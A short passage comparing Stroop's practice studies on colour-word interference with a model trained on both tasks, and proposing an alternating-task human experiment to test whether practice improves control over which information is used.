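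That does not mean models learn to filter better than people, because Stroop's students practised only one of the two tasks, while the model practised both on the same videos. The students also made very few errors on either task before practising, so practice mainly made them faster. A closer comparison would have people alternate between naming the ink colour and reading the word on the same conflicting displays for several days, then test both tasks. If interference fell in both directions, practice would have improved their control over which information they used, rather than just strengthening one habit at the expense of the other.
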